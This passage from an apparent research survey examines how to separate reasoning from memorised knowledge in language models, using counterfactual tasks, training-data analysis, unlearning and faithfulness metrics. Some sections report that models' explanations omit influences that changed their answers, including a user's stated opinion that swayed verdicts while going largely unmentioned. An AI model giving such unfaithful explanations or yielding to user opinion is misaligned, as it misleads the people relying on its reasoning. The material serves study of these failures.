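The two versions differed in more than the use of code. Without code, GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer. With code, it could write out its reasoning, and usually did. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning, as it did with shift ciphers. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would separate the two effects.

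The wrong answers could help to decide between the explanations. For k w b f, they would look like this:

- A model that miscounts in the shuffled alphabet might answer k w b z, which is one place on instead of two.
- A model that returns to the ordinary alphabet might answer k w b h, since h comes two places after f.
- A model that has found a simpler rule might answer k w b m, because replacing the last letter with m also fits the example.

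Webb and colleagues did examine the third kind. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46%) followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of the errors made by the people Lewis and Mitchell had tested. Counting such answers as failures of analogy would clearly be too harsh. But testing the critics' claim requires knowing how many of the errors GPT-4 made without code follow the ordinary alphabet.

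A comprehension check like the one for base 9 is also relevant here. If a model can't say which letter follows f in the shuffled alphabet, its failure on the puzzle isn't evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. If it can, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for failure when the gap is only one place.

The evidence supports Webb and colleagues against the broadest version of the objection. GPT-4 could find the relation in a shuffled alphabet once it had a reliable way to look up letters' positions, so its lower score didn't prove that it could only copy familiar puzzles. The evidence for their positive claim is weaker, because the code that removed the counting also removed much of what made the puzzle unfamiliar. It turned the letters into numbers, and moving from 15 to 17 and then from 6 to 8 is a far more familiar problem than moving through a shuffled alphabet. Whether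 that was a fair correction depends on whether using an unfamiliar order is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill, which can't be determined from the scores.

### What success shows

A model that answers 100 to 27 + 62 in base 9, and gets similar sums right, can depart from the base-10 answer when instructed to. This is evidence that it can do more than repeat familiar answers. But it may still have used its memorised base-10 procedure for the central step, the addition. It could have converted both numbers to base 10, added 25 and 56 to get 81, and converted the result back to base 9.

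Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about some of their other tasks. In the logic task, they made the premises absurd by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could undo the substitution and solve the original problem, perhaps from memory. They suspect this is one reason the models did relatively well on the task. Changes that affect every step, such as a new number base, make this shortcut harder but don't rule it out.

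Success with one altered rule also doesn't reliably predict success with others. O'Brien and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight of their nine changes and then tested it on the ninth. Accuracy rose by 31 points when the ninth change was to make the result negative, but fell by 26 points when it was to swap two digits.

Above all, success on the changed task doesn't establish what the model does on the usual one. Writing "base 9" in the prompt may lead a model to work column by column, even if it answers ordinary sums in a quicker way. It could carry correctly in base 9 and still get 85 for 47 + 38 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Failure on the changed task doesn't establish this either. A person who knows how to carry but has never learned the base-9 addition facts will make many mistakes in base 9, and those mistakes would be a bad reason to think they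 add in base 10 by reciting answers.

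## Evidence from what the model was trained on

Wang and colleagues inferred prior knowledge from stable accuracy, and tests with changed rules also rely only on a model's answers. Other researchers address the pretraining-knowledge confound more directly by examining or altering the training text. A researcher who knows how often the number 24 appeared in a model's training text, or which documents made the model's answer more likely, has evidence of its prior knowledge that doesn't come from the answers under study. These studies range from simple correlations between the training text and a model's accuracy to more ambitious experiments that change what a model has learned and measure the effect.

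### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, a public collection of 800 GB of mostly English text. They then tested three open models trained on it, the largest being GPT-J. For some questions, the models had to convert units of time, such as hours into minutes. For the arithmetic questions, they had to add or multiply two numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50.

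Their measure is the *performance gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

The frequency can count every appearance of the first number, or only its appearances within a few words of the second number or of the answer. These are GPT-J's results on the arithmetic questions with two demonstrations. Gaps are in percentage points. In the last two rows, the prompt replaced the operation with a "#", so the model had to infer it from the demonstrations.

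| Task | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication written as # | 3.1% | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Addition written as # | 7.8% | 18.1 | 28.3 |

With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the hidden addition task rose to 26.2%, and the accuracy gap between common and rare first numbers rose to 38.5 points, so the extra demonstrations helped most with numbers common in pretraining. Some widening is expected when accuracy starts near zero, but an experimenter who saw only the average might have credited the whole improvement to the demonstrations.

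Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned arithmetic should do about as well on rare numbers as on common ones. But they make no causal claim and acknowledge that other factors may explain the correlation between frequency and accuracy. One such factor is difficulty, since small and round numbers such as 10 are probably both common and easy to multiply. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for a few comparisons, such as the difference of more than 20 points in GPT-J's accuracy between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23.

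Even if the effect of frequency were purely causal, it would not show that the model had stored the answers. The model could run the same procedure on every number and make fewer mistakes on those that appeared most often in training. The gap is larger when frequency is measured by how often the first number appears with the answer. Stored answers would produce this pattern, but small products are likely to be both common and easy, which could also produce it.

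### Copying random tokens

Using a task that takes the same steps whatever the tokens are can reduce the problem of difficulty. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave models ten random tokens followed by an eleventh, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again. The model had to supply the eleventh. They used the Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 12 billion weights and come with *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

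A random sequence this long almost certainly never appeared in the training text, so a stored answer can't explain success. When the tokens were ordinary words, every model with at least 410 million weights scored between 98.6% and 99.9%.

Copying accuracy fell when the tokens were rarer. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from the number that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, assigns to each token. Tokenizers generally give lower numbers to more common pieces of text. Measuring frequency directly is difficult because counting every token in a huge corpus takes a lot of computation, and the developers of many models don't disclose their training data. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between a token's number and copying accuracy was −0.76.

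Across the checkpoints, copying first became reliable for common tokens, at around 1,000 training steps, when the gap between common and rare tokens was largest. The gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant for the remaining 120,000 or so steps. The pattern was similar in all the models that could do the task. Niu and colleagues conclude that neither longer training nor a larger model is likely to remove the gap, though they examined training only in models with at most 12 billion weights.

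Small changes to the task also affected accuracy. Inserting ten random tokens into the pattern, and a different ten into its repetition, lowered the largest model's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the demonstrations showed which of four tokens to repeat. The same model was right 90% of the time when the correct token was the last of the four and 22% when it was the second.

Niu and colleagues place in-context learning between memorisation and a full symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well on any symbols. They have good reason to reject memorised answers. But a model could learn the procedure "find the earlier copy and repeat what came next" in pretraining, so their result doesn't remove the confound of memorised procedures.

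The case against a symbolic algorithm is weaker. The results contradict Olsson and colleagues' earlier claim that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are. But a network could contain a general copying procedure that fails on rare tokens because the network hasn't learned to represent them well. A token's number may also correlate with things other than frequency, such as whether the token is a whole word or a fragment.

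### Which documents influenced an answer

Frequencies are little help in identifying which documents a model learned from when it learned to solve a problem. The direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model, and compare the two models' answers, but doing this for millions of documents is impossible in practice. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how the finished model's weights would shift if the document had counted slightly more or less in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

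A toy model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 100 numbers. The average is 50, and one of the numbers is 149. Removing the 149 and recomputing gives 49, a fall of exactly 1. An influence function estimates the fall from the rate at which the average changes as the 149 counts for less, and predicts 0.99. The prediction is close because the model is simple and the change is small.

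For a language model, let $f$ be the log probability of the answer and $L(x)$ the model's prediction error on document $x$. The influence of $x$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla f^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

The last term, $\nabla L(x)$, describes how the error on the document changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Together they give the shift in the weights, and $\nabla f$ converts that shift into a change in the log probability of the answer.

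Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they first measured what the models could do without demonstrations, and chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

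For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Text that explained or carried out a method ranked highly instead. For the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or program for calculating a slope in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. One such document contained JavaScript that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$.

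A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation among slope questions, Ruis and colleagues wrote questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared for those. They conclude that the models' approach to these problems is more like applying procedures learned from many documents than retrieving an answer.

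This is much better evidence of memorised procedures than stable accuracy is, but it has several weaknesses. The ranking covers only a sample of the training text, which may have left out the documents that mattered most. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers that had little influence. In a partial search, they found such answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. But they found answers to only three steps in the slope and equation problems, so those answers may be missing from the influential documents because the sample hardly contained them.

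The estimate is also far cruder than in the example with one weight. It leaves out attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, and ignores the models' later training on instructions. Ruis and colleagues tested the method on a model that they had trained further on a smaller dataset. Removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites less successful results from other researchers. In some of that work, influence functions were sometimes no better at finding relevant documents than keyword search, which takes little compute. In other work, documents that did not state a fact received high scores for it.

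The score covers the whole written solution, which is mostly intermediate steps rather than the final answer. A document containing the slope formula could make the model more likely to write out the formula without determining how the network subtracts one number from another.

### Editing the training text

Nadkarni and colleagues changed the training text and retrained the model instead of estimating the text's effect. They used OLMo 2, an open family of models whose developers released checkpoints of the weights and the training text in the order it was used. They could therefore return to a checkpoint, replace some of the documents that came next, and repeat that part of training with everything else the same.

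Researchers first identified facts that a model began to answer correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right, such as that Picasa is a product of Google. In the stretch of training just before that checkpoint, they then replaced the documents that mentioned both names. These documents made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the text in that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model could score by always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models no longer learned the facts in that stretch. This replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, yet accuracy on other facts barely changed.

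Conversely, moving documents that mentioned both names to an earlier point in training led the models to learn more of the facts early. Correlations between frequency and accuracy had suggested that such documents matter. These experiments confirm that and also show, as a correlation could not, that the documents are only part of the cause.

Exam questions often contain no convenient pair of names, so the researchers found relevant documents with a keyword search. Replacing these documents lowered the 1-billion-weight model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. Moving relevant documents earlier in training raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 11.9% to 59.4% on questions it would normally have learned later. Retraining on the same text gave slightly different results each time, so they repeated every run three or five times.

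The retraining lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, early in pretraining. The experiment therefore identifies what helped a model learn a fact at that stage, and a model that didn't learn the fact then might well learn it later.

More importantly for the confound, these are facts, not procedures. A search for "Picasa" finds the documents about Picasa, but no keyword finds every document from which a model might learn to carry a 1. If Ruis and colleagues are right that models draw on many documents for a procedure, a researcher would also have to remove far more text. Adding text is easier. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract procedural data before ordinary text speeds up training and improves their performance on language, code and informal mathematics. This is causal evidence that procedures in the training text affect a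 model's abilities, but it doesn't show which procedure a model used to produce any particular answer.

### Removing an algorithm

A cheaper way to remove a procedure is *unlearning*, which means training a finished model further so that it no longer reveals particular knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used it on 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network. They wanted to know whether a model could work out an algorithm it could no longer recall. Training a new model on text that never mentions the algorithm would have been a cleaner test, but they judged it too expensive.

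For each algorithm, the model was first trained to decline questions about it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded readable replies that revealed nothing about the algorithm, with a second model acting as judge. All the questions were about the concept, and the training included none of the programming problems used later in the test.

To check for forgetting, Zhao and colleagues asked multiple-choice and open questions about the algorithm, and the judge read both the reasoning and the answer. On average, the judge found no knowledge of the algorithm in 90% to 96% of replies, depending on the model. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress, with no knowledge found in 72% to 82% of replies.

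The model then had to write a program to solve a problem that needed the algorithm, under a time limit that ruled out slower methods. It could run code, and after a failure it received comments from a copy of itself. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts for each.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
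|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models between them recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rates as easier, and the nine that no model recovered included all six that it rates as hardest. Zhao and colleagues infer that the models have limited ability to invent algorithms of this kind and depend heavily on memorization.

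The drop after unlearning supports the second claim better than the first. A model may fail to reinvent an algorithm because unlearning damaged its ability to use that algorithm. Zhao and colleagues reply that step-by-step hints restored most of the lost performance, but this is true only on average, not for every algorithm. With step-by-step instructions for Manacher's algorithm, which finds palindromes in a text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded 99.2% of the time before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. If a model often can't follow a written description of an algorithm, its failure to reinvent the algorithm is weak evidence about whether it could have invented it.

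However, Gemma's success rate on the problems for Dijkstra's algorithm rose from 52.3% before unlearning to 88.3% afterwards, although its score on a general coding test fell slightly. The success rate must therefore depend on more than how much the model remembers. Zhao and colleagues ran the unlearning only once for each combination of model and algorithm, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

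### Hidden or gone

Another of their experiments shows that a failure is weak evidence about what knowledge a model has stored. They left the weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing the tokens that begin the names of algorithms. The success rate fell by an average of 23 points across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion weights. On the Stoer-Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 69.5% to zero and Gemma-4-12B from 93.0% to zero.

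Nothing had removed the algorithm from either model. Blocking the tokens also lowered scores on a mathematics competition by 6 points on average, but this general harm is far too small to explain a fall to zero. The names seem to help models retrieve the algorithm, so a model that scores zero after unlearning may still store the whole procedure.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the usual standard for unlearning, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Questions about the algorithm only partly test this. The paper shows that further training on harmless text that doesn't contain the forgotten content can bring that content back.

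*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the part of a network that produces its output can suppress an answer while its internal states still carry the information. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten knowledge by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations and suggests that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) restored some of the supposedly lost knowledge just by emphasising key words in the question. This makes Zhao and colleagues' hints harder to interpret. On the Bellman-Ford algorithm, another method for finding shortest routes, a general hint raised the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from zero to 83.6%. The hint may have supplied an idea the model lacked or helped it retrieve an algorithm that unlearning had not removed.

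Zhao and colleagues accept that unlearning may not remove all the targeted knowledge. They treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent, because they reason that any leftover knowledge can only help. This reasoning would hold if unlearning did no other damage, but the results for Manacher's algorithm suggest that it sometimes does.

None of these studies combines control over the training text with the corrupted demonstrations that first raised the problem. A researcher could do this by training two small models on the same text, except that the second model's copy contains no sums that need a carry. The researcher would then give both models the demonstrations that drop the carry, followed by 47 + 38. If the first model answered 85 and the second 75, and the two did equally well on sums without a carry, that would be good evidence that the first model's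 knowledge from pretraining had overridden the demonstrations.

This is feasible only for small models with open training data. Ruis and colleagues could study larger models because Cohere gave them access to its data. Most outside researchers don't have such access, so they can't count the relevant documents in a leading commercial model's training data, let alone remove them. For these models, a question-only control is often the best available measure of what the model already knew.

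## Token probabilities, and how large a change must be to count

Most of the tests so far, including the question-only control, count answers. Such a count misses some changes, as in the earlier invented example where 85 remains the top answer to 47 + 38 after demonstrations that drop the carry. The table fills in that example.

| Answer | Probability after correct demonstrations | Probability after faulty ones |
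|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 75 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Counting top answers shows no effect because 85 is the most likely answer in both cases, but the probabilities show that the faulty demonstrations made the answer 75 forty times as likely. Repeated sampling would also reveal the change, since 85 would come up in about 98 of 100 runs without the faulty demonstrations and about 55 with them. However, many experiments run each prompt only once.

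Counting answers can also exaggerate small effects. Siegel and colleagues point out that a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% does not.

### Whether explanations mention what mattered

Siegel and colleagues wanted to improve a test by Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the model's explanation should mention the inserted word. The test doesn't count words that shift the probabilities without changing the answer. A model can also pass by repeating the whole question in its explanation, since that always includes the inserted word.

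The replacement first measures how much each inserted word shifted the model's predictions. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion, the *total variation distance* is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

This distance is the amount of probability that moved from some answers to others. In the invented example, it is half the sum of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.04, or 0.43. In a real case, Llama 2 classified the claim that children are playing childish games as contradicting a picture of them napping. When the researchers changed "playing" to "gloriously playing", the distance was 0.21 but the answer stayed the same, so the older test would have discarded the case.

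The second step checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Let $I_i$ be the distance for insertion $i$, and let $M_i$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)(M_i - \bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}}$$

CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test. Here are invented results for four inserted words and three models that differ only in their explanations.

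| Inserted word | Distance | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | mentions it | mentions it | mentions it |
| Second | 0.50 | mentions it | omits it | mentions it |
| Third | 0.10 | omits it | mentions it | mentions it |
| Fourth | 0.02 | omits it | omits it | mentions it |
| **CCT** | | 0.96 | 0.25 | undefined |

If only the first two words changed the answer, models A and C would both get a perfect score on the older test. But C mentions everything, so a reader can't tell from its explanations which words mattered.

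Something similar happened with real models. These results are for the largest Llama 2 model, which explained each answer after giving it.

| Task | Explanations that omitted a decisive word | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24% | 0.08 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70% | 0.17 |

The explanations of the five-option questions look the most faithful by the older test and the least faithful by the correlation. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had mattered.

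The CCT scores an explanation only on whether the word appears in it, so an explanation that mentions "joyous" and then says something illogical about it scores as well as a sensible one. The size of the shift is a sound measurement, but the correlation is a rather weak test of what the explanation says.

### Comparing contributions to the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's proposed measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require a reworded question. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if each part of the question contributed about as much to the explanation as it did to the answer. The calculation has five steps.

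1. Hide some of the input tokens and record the probability of the answer the model gave. Repeat this with different tokens hidden.
2. For each token, average how much revealing it raises that probability. This average is the token's *Shapley value*, a quantity from game theory that divides a team's winnings fairly among its members.
3. Divide each value by the sum of their sizes, which turns it into a share of the total contribution. A share is negative if the token made the answer less likely.
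4. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
5. Compare the two lists of shares.

For an input of $N$ tokens, let $v(S)$ be the probability of the answer when the model sees only the tokens in the set $S$. The Shapley value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose the only two input tokens are 47 and 38, and the probability of 85 is 0.02 with neither visible, 0.10 with only 47, 0.06 with only 38, and 0.98 with both. Revealing 47 adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.92 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.50. The value for 38 is 0.46, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.98. Their shares of that rise are 0.52 and 0.48.

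If $c_j$ is a token's share for the answer and $e_j$ its share for the explanation, the final score is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the shares match and −1 when they are exactly opposed. It would be 0.81 if the explanation's shares were 0.90 for 47 and 0.10 for 38. A real question has far too many sets of tokens to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample about twice as many sets as there are tokens.

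Across 11 models and three of Parcalabescu and Frank's tasks, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the models generally used the question in quite different ways when answering and when explaining their answers. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, and model size made no clear difference. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated some of the tests, CC-SHAP results varied much less from run to run than those of older tests.

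A particular score is harder to interpret. The 0.35 came from GPT-2, on a task where it was right 49% of the time and guessing would give 50%, so a model can evidently use its input consistently while doing no better than chance. A low score is ambiguous too. Writing a sentence involves choices of grammar and vocabulary that giving an answer doesn't, and a model might rely on other words for those choices even if its explanation is accurate.

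### One response under two prompts

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and two runs of the same prompt can differ throughout. If a researcher changes the prompt and compares the new text with the old, some of the differences will be due to chance. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by holding the response fixed. They take a response the model has already written, run the model over it under each prompt, and compare its next-token predictions at every position.

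If $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the changed one and $y_{<t}$ the response before position $t$, the difference at that position is

$$D_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x', y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x', y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. This is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and increases as they move apart. To save computation, Im and colleagues include only the more likely tokens at each position.

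They used the method on posts in which people describe a conflict and a model must judge whether the author is in the wrong. The changed prompt adds that the user thinks the author is in the wrong. This remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. But a keyword search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that acknowledged the remark. Someone reading Gemma's responses would therefore rarely learn that the user had expressed an opinion.

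To find which positions in the prompt carry this influence, Im and colleagues trained a small extra network to adjust the model's activations so that its predictions under one prompt resembled those under the other. The most effective adjustments were concentrated at the wording of the question and at filler such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. The researchers then checked this in the unmodified models with activation patching. Copying the activations at those positions from one run into the other closed 16% of the gap in predictions for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek.

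That is several times more than Im and colleagues got by patching the same number of random positions, so the locations matter. They call it a substantial part of the influence, but over 80% of the gap remained. They tested only one remark on one kind of question.

Holding the response fixed can show when an influence entered the text, but not how much of the later argument followed from it. Suppose the user's remark leads a model to begin with "The author overreacted". Once that sentence is in the context, the model will probably go on to criticise the author under either prompt. $D_t$ would then be large at the opening and small afterwards, even if the later criticism also resulted from the remark.

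### Resampling from the middle of a chain

A researcher has to let the model keep writing to see those later consequences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted a reasoning model with 14 billion weights 100 times from each sentence of its own chains of thought. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

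For a sentence $S$, they compared the final answers from runs that kept $S$ with those from runs that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T$. If $T$ means much the same as $S$, the comparison isn't informative, so they counted only the runs in which the two differed in meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

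One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each would give 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially led toward 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply.

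Bogdan and colleagues also made the model answer after each sentence, as in the truncation test by Lanham and colleagues. The test missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had a good plan at that point but hadn't carried it out.

Across all the chains, calculations shifted the answer most when answers were forced. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations did. These results are compatible. Once a chain includes a plan to convert to decimal, the model will nearly always do the conversion, so the calculation is necessary but follows from the plan. A truncation test would attribute the whole change in the answer to the calculation.

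The replacement sentences come from the model itself, so they are less artificial than a mistake planted by a researcher. Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's importance. If the model would have mentioned converting to decimal a few lines later anyway, removing the first mention makes little difference. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called overdetermination, and describe the work as preliminary. The main results come from one model and 20 chains.

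Chance also produces apparent effects. If the true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from 100 runs is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates by about 7. Even if no sentence had any effect, about one comparison in twenty would show a difference of 14 points or more, giving about seven false positives in a chain of 144 sentences. Averages over a category of sentences are less vulnerable to this noise than estimates for single sentences.

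### Rewording as a baseline

A finer measure makes it easier to find effects, including meaningless ones. Almost any change to a prompt will shift the probabilities a little, so researchers need a baseline to compare a shift with.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference, about seven questions, isn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

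Swapping the gender also replaces particular words, and the model may react to those for other reasons, so the paraphrase plays the part of a placebo. Let $p_i$ be an original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the edit under study, $p_i''$ a harmless rewording, and $d$ a measure of how far apart the model's predictions are. The quantity to test is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

The edit has a specific effect only if the average of $\Delta_i$ exceeds zero by more than chance would explain. In the example of 47 + 38, the dropped carry shifted the predictions by 0.43. That shift would be convincing if an equally extensive but harmless rewording of the demonstrations shifted the predictions by only 0.03, but the experimenter would learn very little about carrying if the rewording shifted them by 0.40.

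The rewording has to be as extensive as the edit it is compared with, because larger edits have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's rate of changed answers on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Their other experiments therefore matched the paraphrase to the length of each edit. In the first comparison, paraphrasing a whole sentence may have been a bigger change than swapping a few pronouns, so that result alone doesn't rule out a special sensitivity to gender.

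A replication with matched paraphrases retested an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant, all for a more colourful writing style on the smaller of two models. Gender had no detectable effect.

Repeating the unedited prompt measures variation from random sampling but not the model's sensitivity to wording, so it isn't a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases of the prompt.

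A baseline this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked it on cases where they expected an effect. Asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer after 87% of gender swaps, far more often than after paraphrases. In a subtler case, Qwen3-32B had to label short biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. Swapping the person's gender to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect far too consistent to be chance. A shift that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%, but the model was nearly always much more certain of its answer, so gender swaps changed that answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

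This bias is real, but an experimenter who counted changed answers could easily have dismissed it. Such counts also ignore the bias's direction. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 14% of answers, but the paraphrase changes them haphazardly while the swap to female always changes them toward less treatment. Only the swap would show bias, even though the counts would match.

An edit may have had an effect even if it didn't beat the baseline. The repeated medical study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a medical history, which would make the baseline too high. The same control would strengthen many experiments on written reasoning. Researchers who plant a mistake in a chain of thought should also test a version that rewords a similar amount of text without adding a mistake.

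### Noise in the tests themselves

Some tests of faithfulness add their own noise. Mohammad and colleagues studied *detectors*, programs that classify a chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful and usually have to be trained to do so. Training starts from a *random seed*, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers trained each detector with four different seeds and measured how often the resulting versions classified the same chains differently.

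For one detector, 28.2% of verdicts changed when the researchers altered a chain in ways that should not have mattered, such as paraphrasing it. Changing the seed alone accounted for 23.2 of those 28.2 points, or 82%. The preprint says that seeds cause over 80% of the instability across all six detectors, but its table supports this only for this detector. For the other five, the share is 27% to 30%. Four of them are at exactly 30%, which would be surprising if the researchers had measured each one separately.

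The figure of over 80% therefore applies to a single detector, and it concerns how researchers train detectors, not the language model's random choice of tokens. The practical advice still holds, because averaging four copies of a detector, each trained with a different seed, made the verdicts more reliable, and a verdict that depends on the seed is not evidence about the language model.

### Two computations behind the same probabilities

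With these controls, token-level evidence can establish how large an effect is, which parts of the prompt it comes from and when it enters the response, but not which computation produced it. In the first example, the faulty demonstrations left 85 with a probability of 0.55 and raised 75 to 0.40. The network might produce these same probabilities either by running ordinary addition and addition without carrying side by side and combining their results, or by running a single procedure that assigns some probability to carrying the 1 and some to not carrying it.

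A longer sum could help distinguish two competing procedures from a single uncertain one. The correct answer to 278 + 356 is 634, and dropping both carries gives 524. Two competing procedures should favour those two answers. A single procedure with separate uncertainty about each carry should also give some probability to 624 and 534, which each drop only one carry. But if the single procedure either makes both carries or drops both, it will favour the same two answers as the competing procedures. If the probabilities also match on every other prompt, the argument about identical response profiles applies to them too, and a researcher would have to examine the activations.

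## Interventions inside the network

A researcher who can read and change a model's activations can test explanations that its answers alone can't settle. Most such studies use probing, activation patching or steering. Probing only detects what information an internal state contains. Patching and steering can give causal evidence, because the researcher changes the state and measures the effect.

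All three techniques intervene in the stack of layers through which a language model passes text (32 layers in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta). The model has a long list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which has thousands of *neurons* that process the information that has reached each token.

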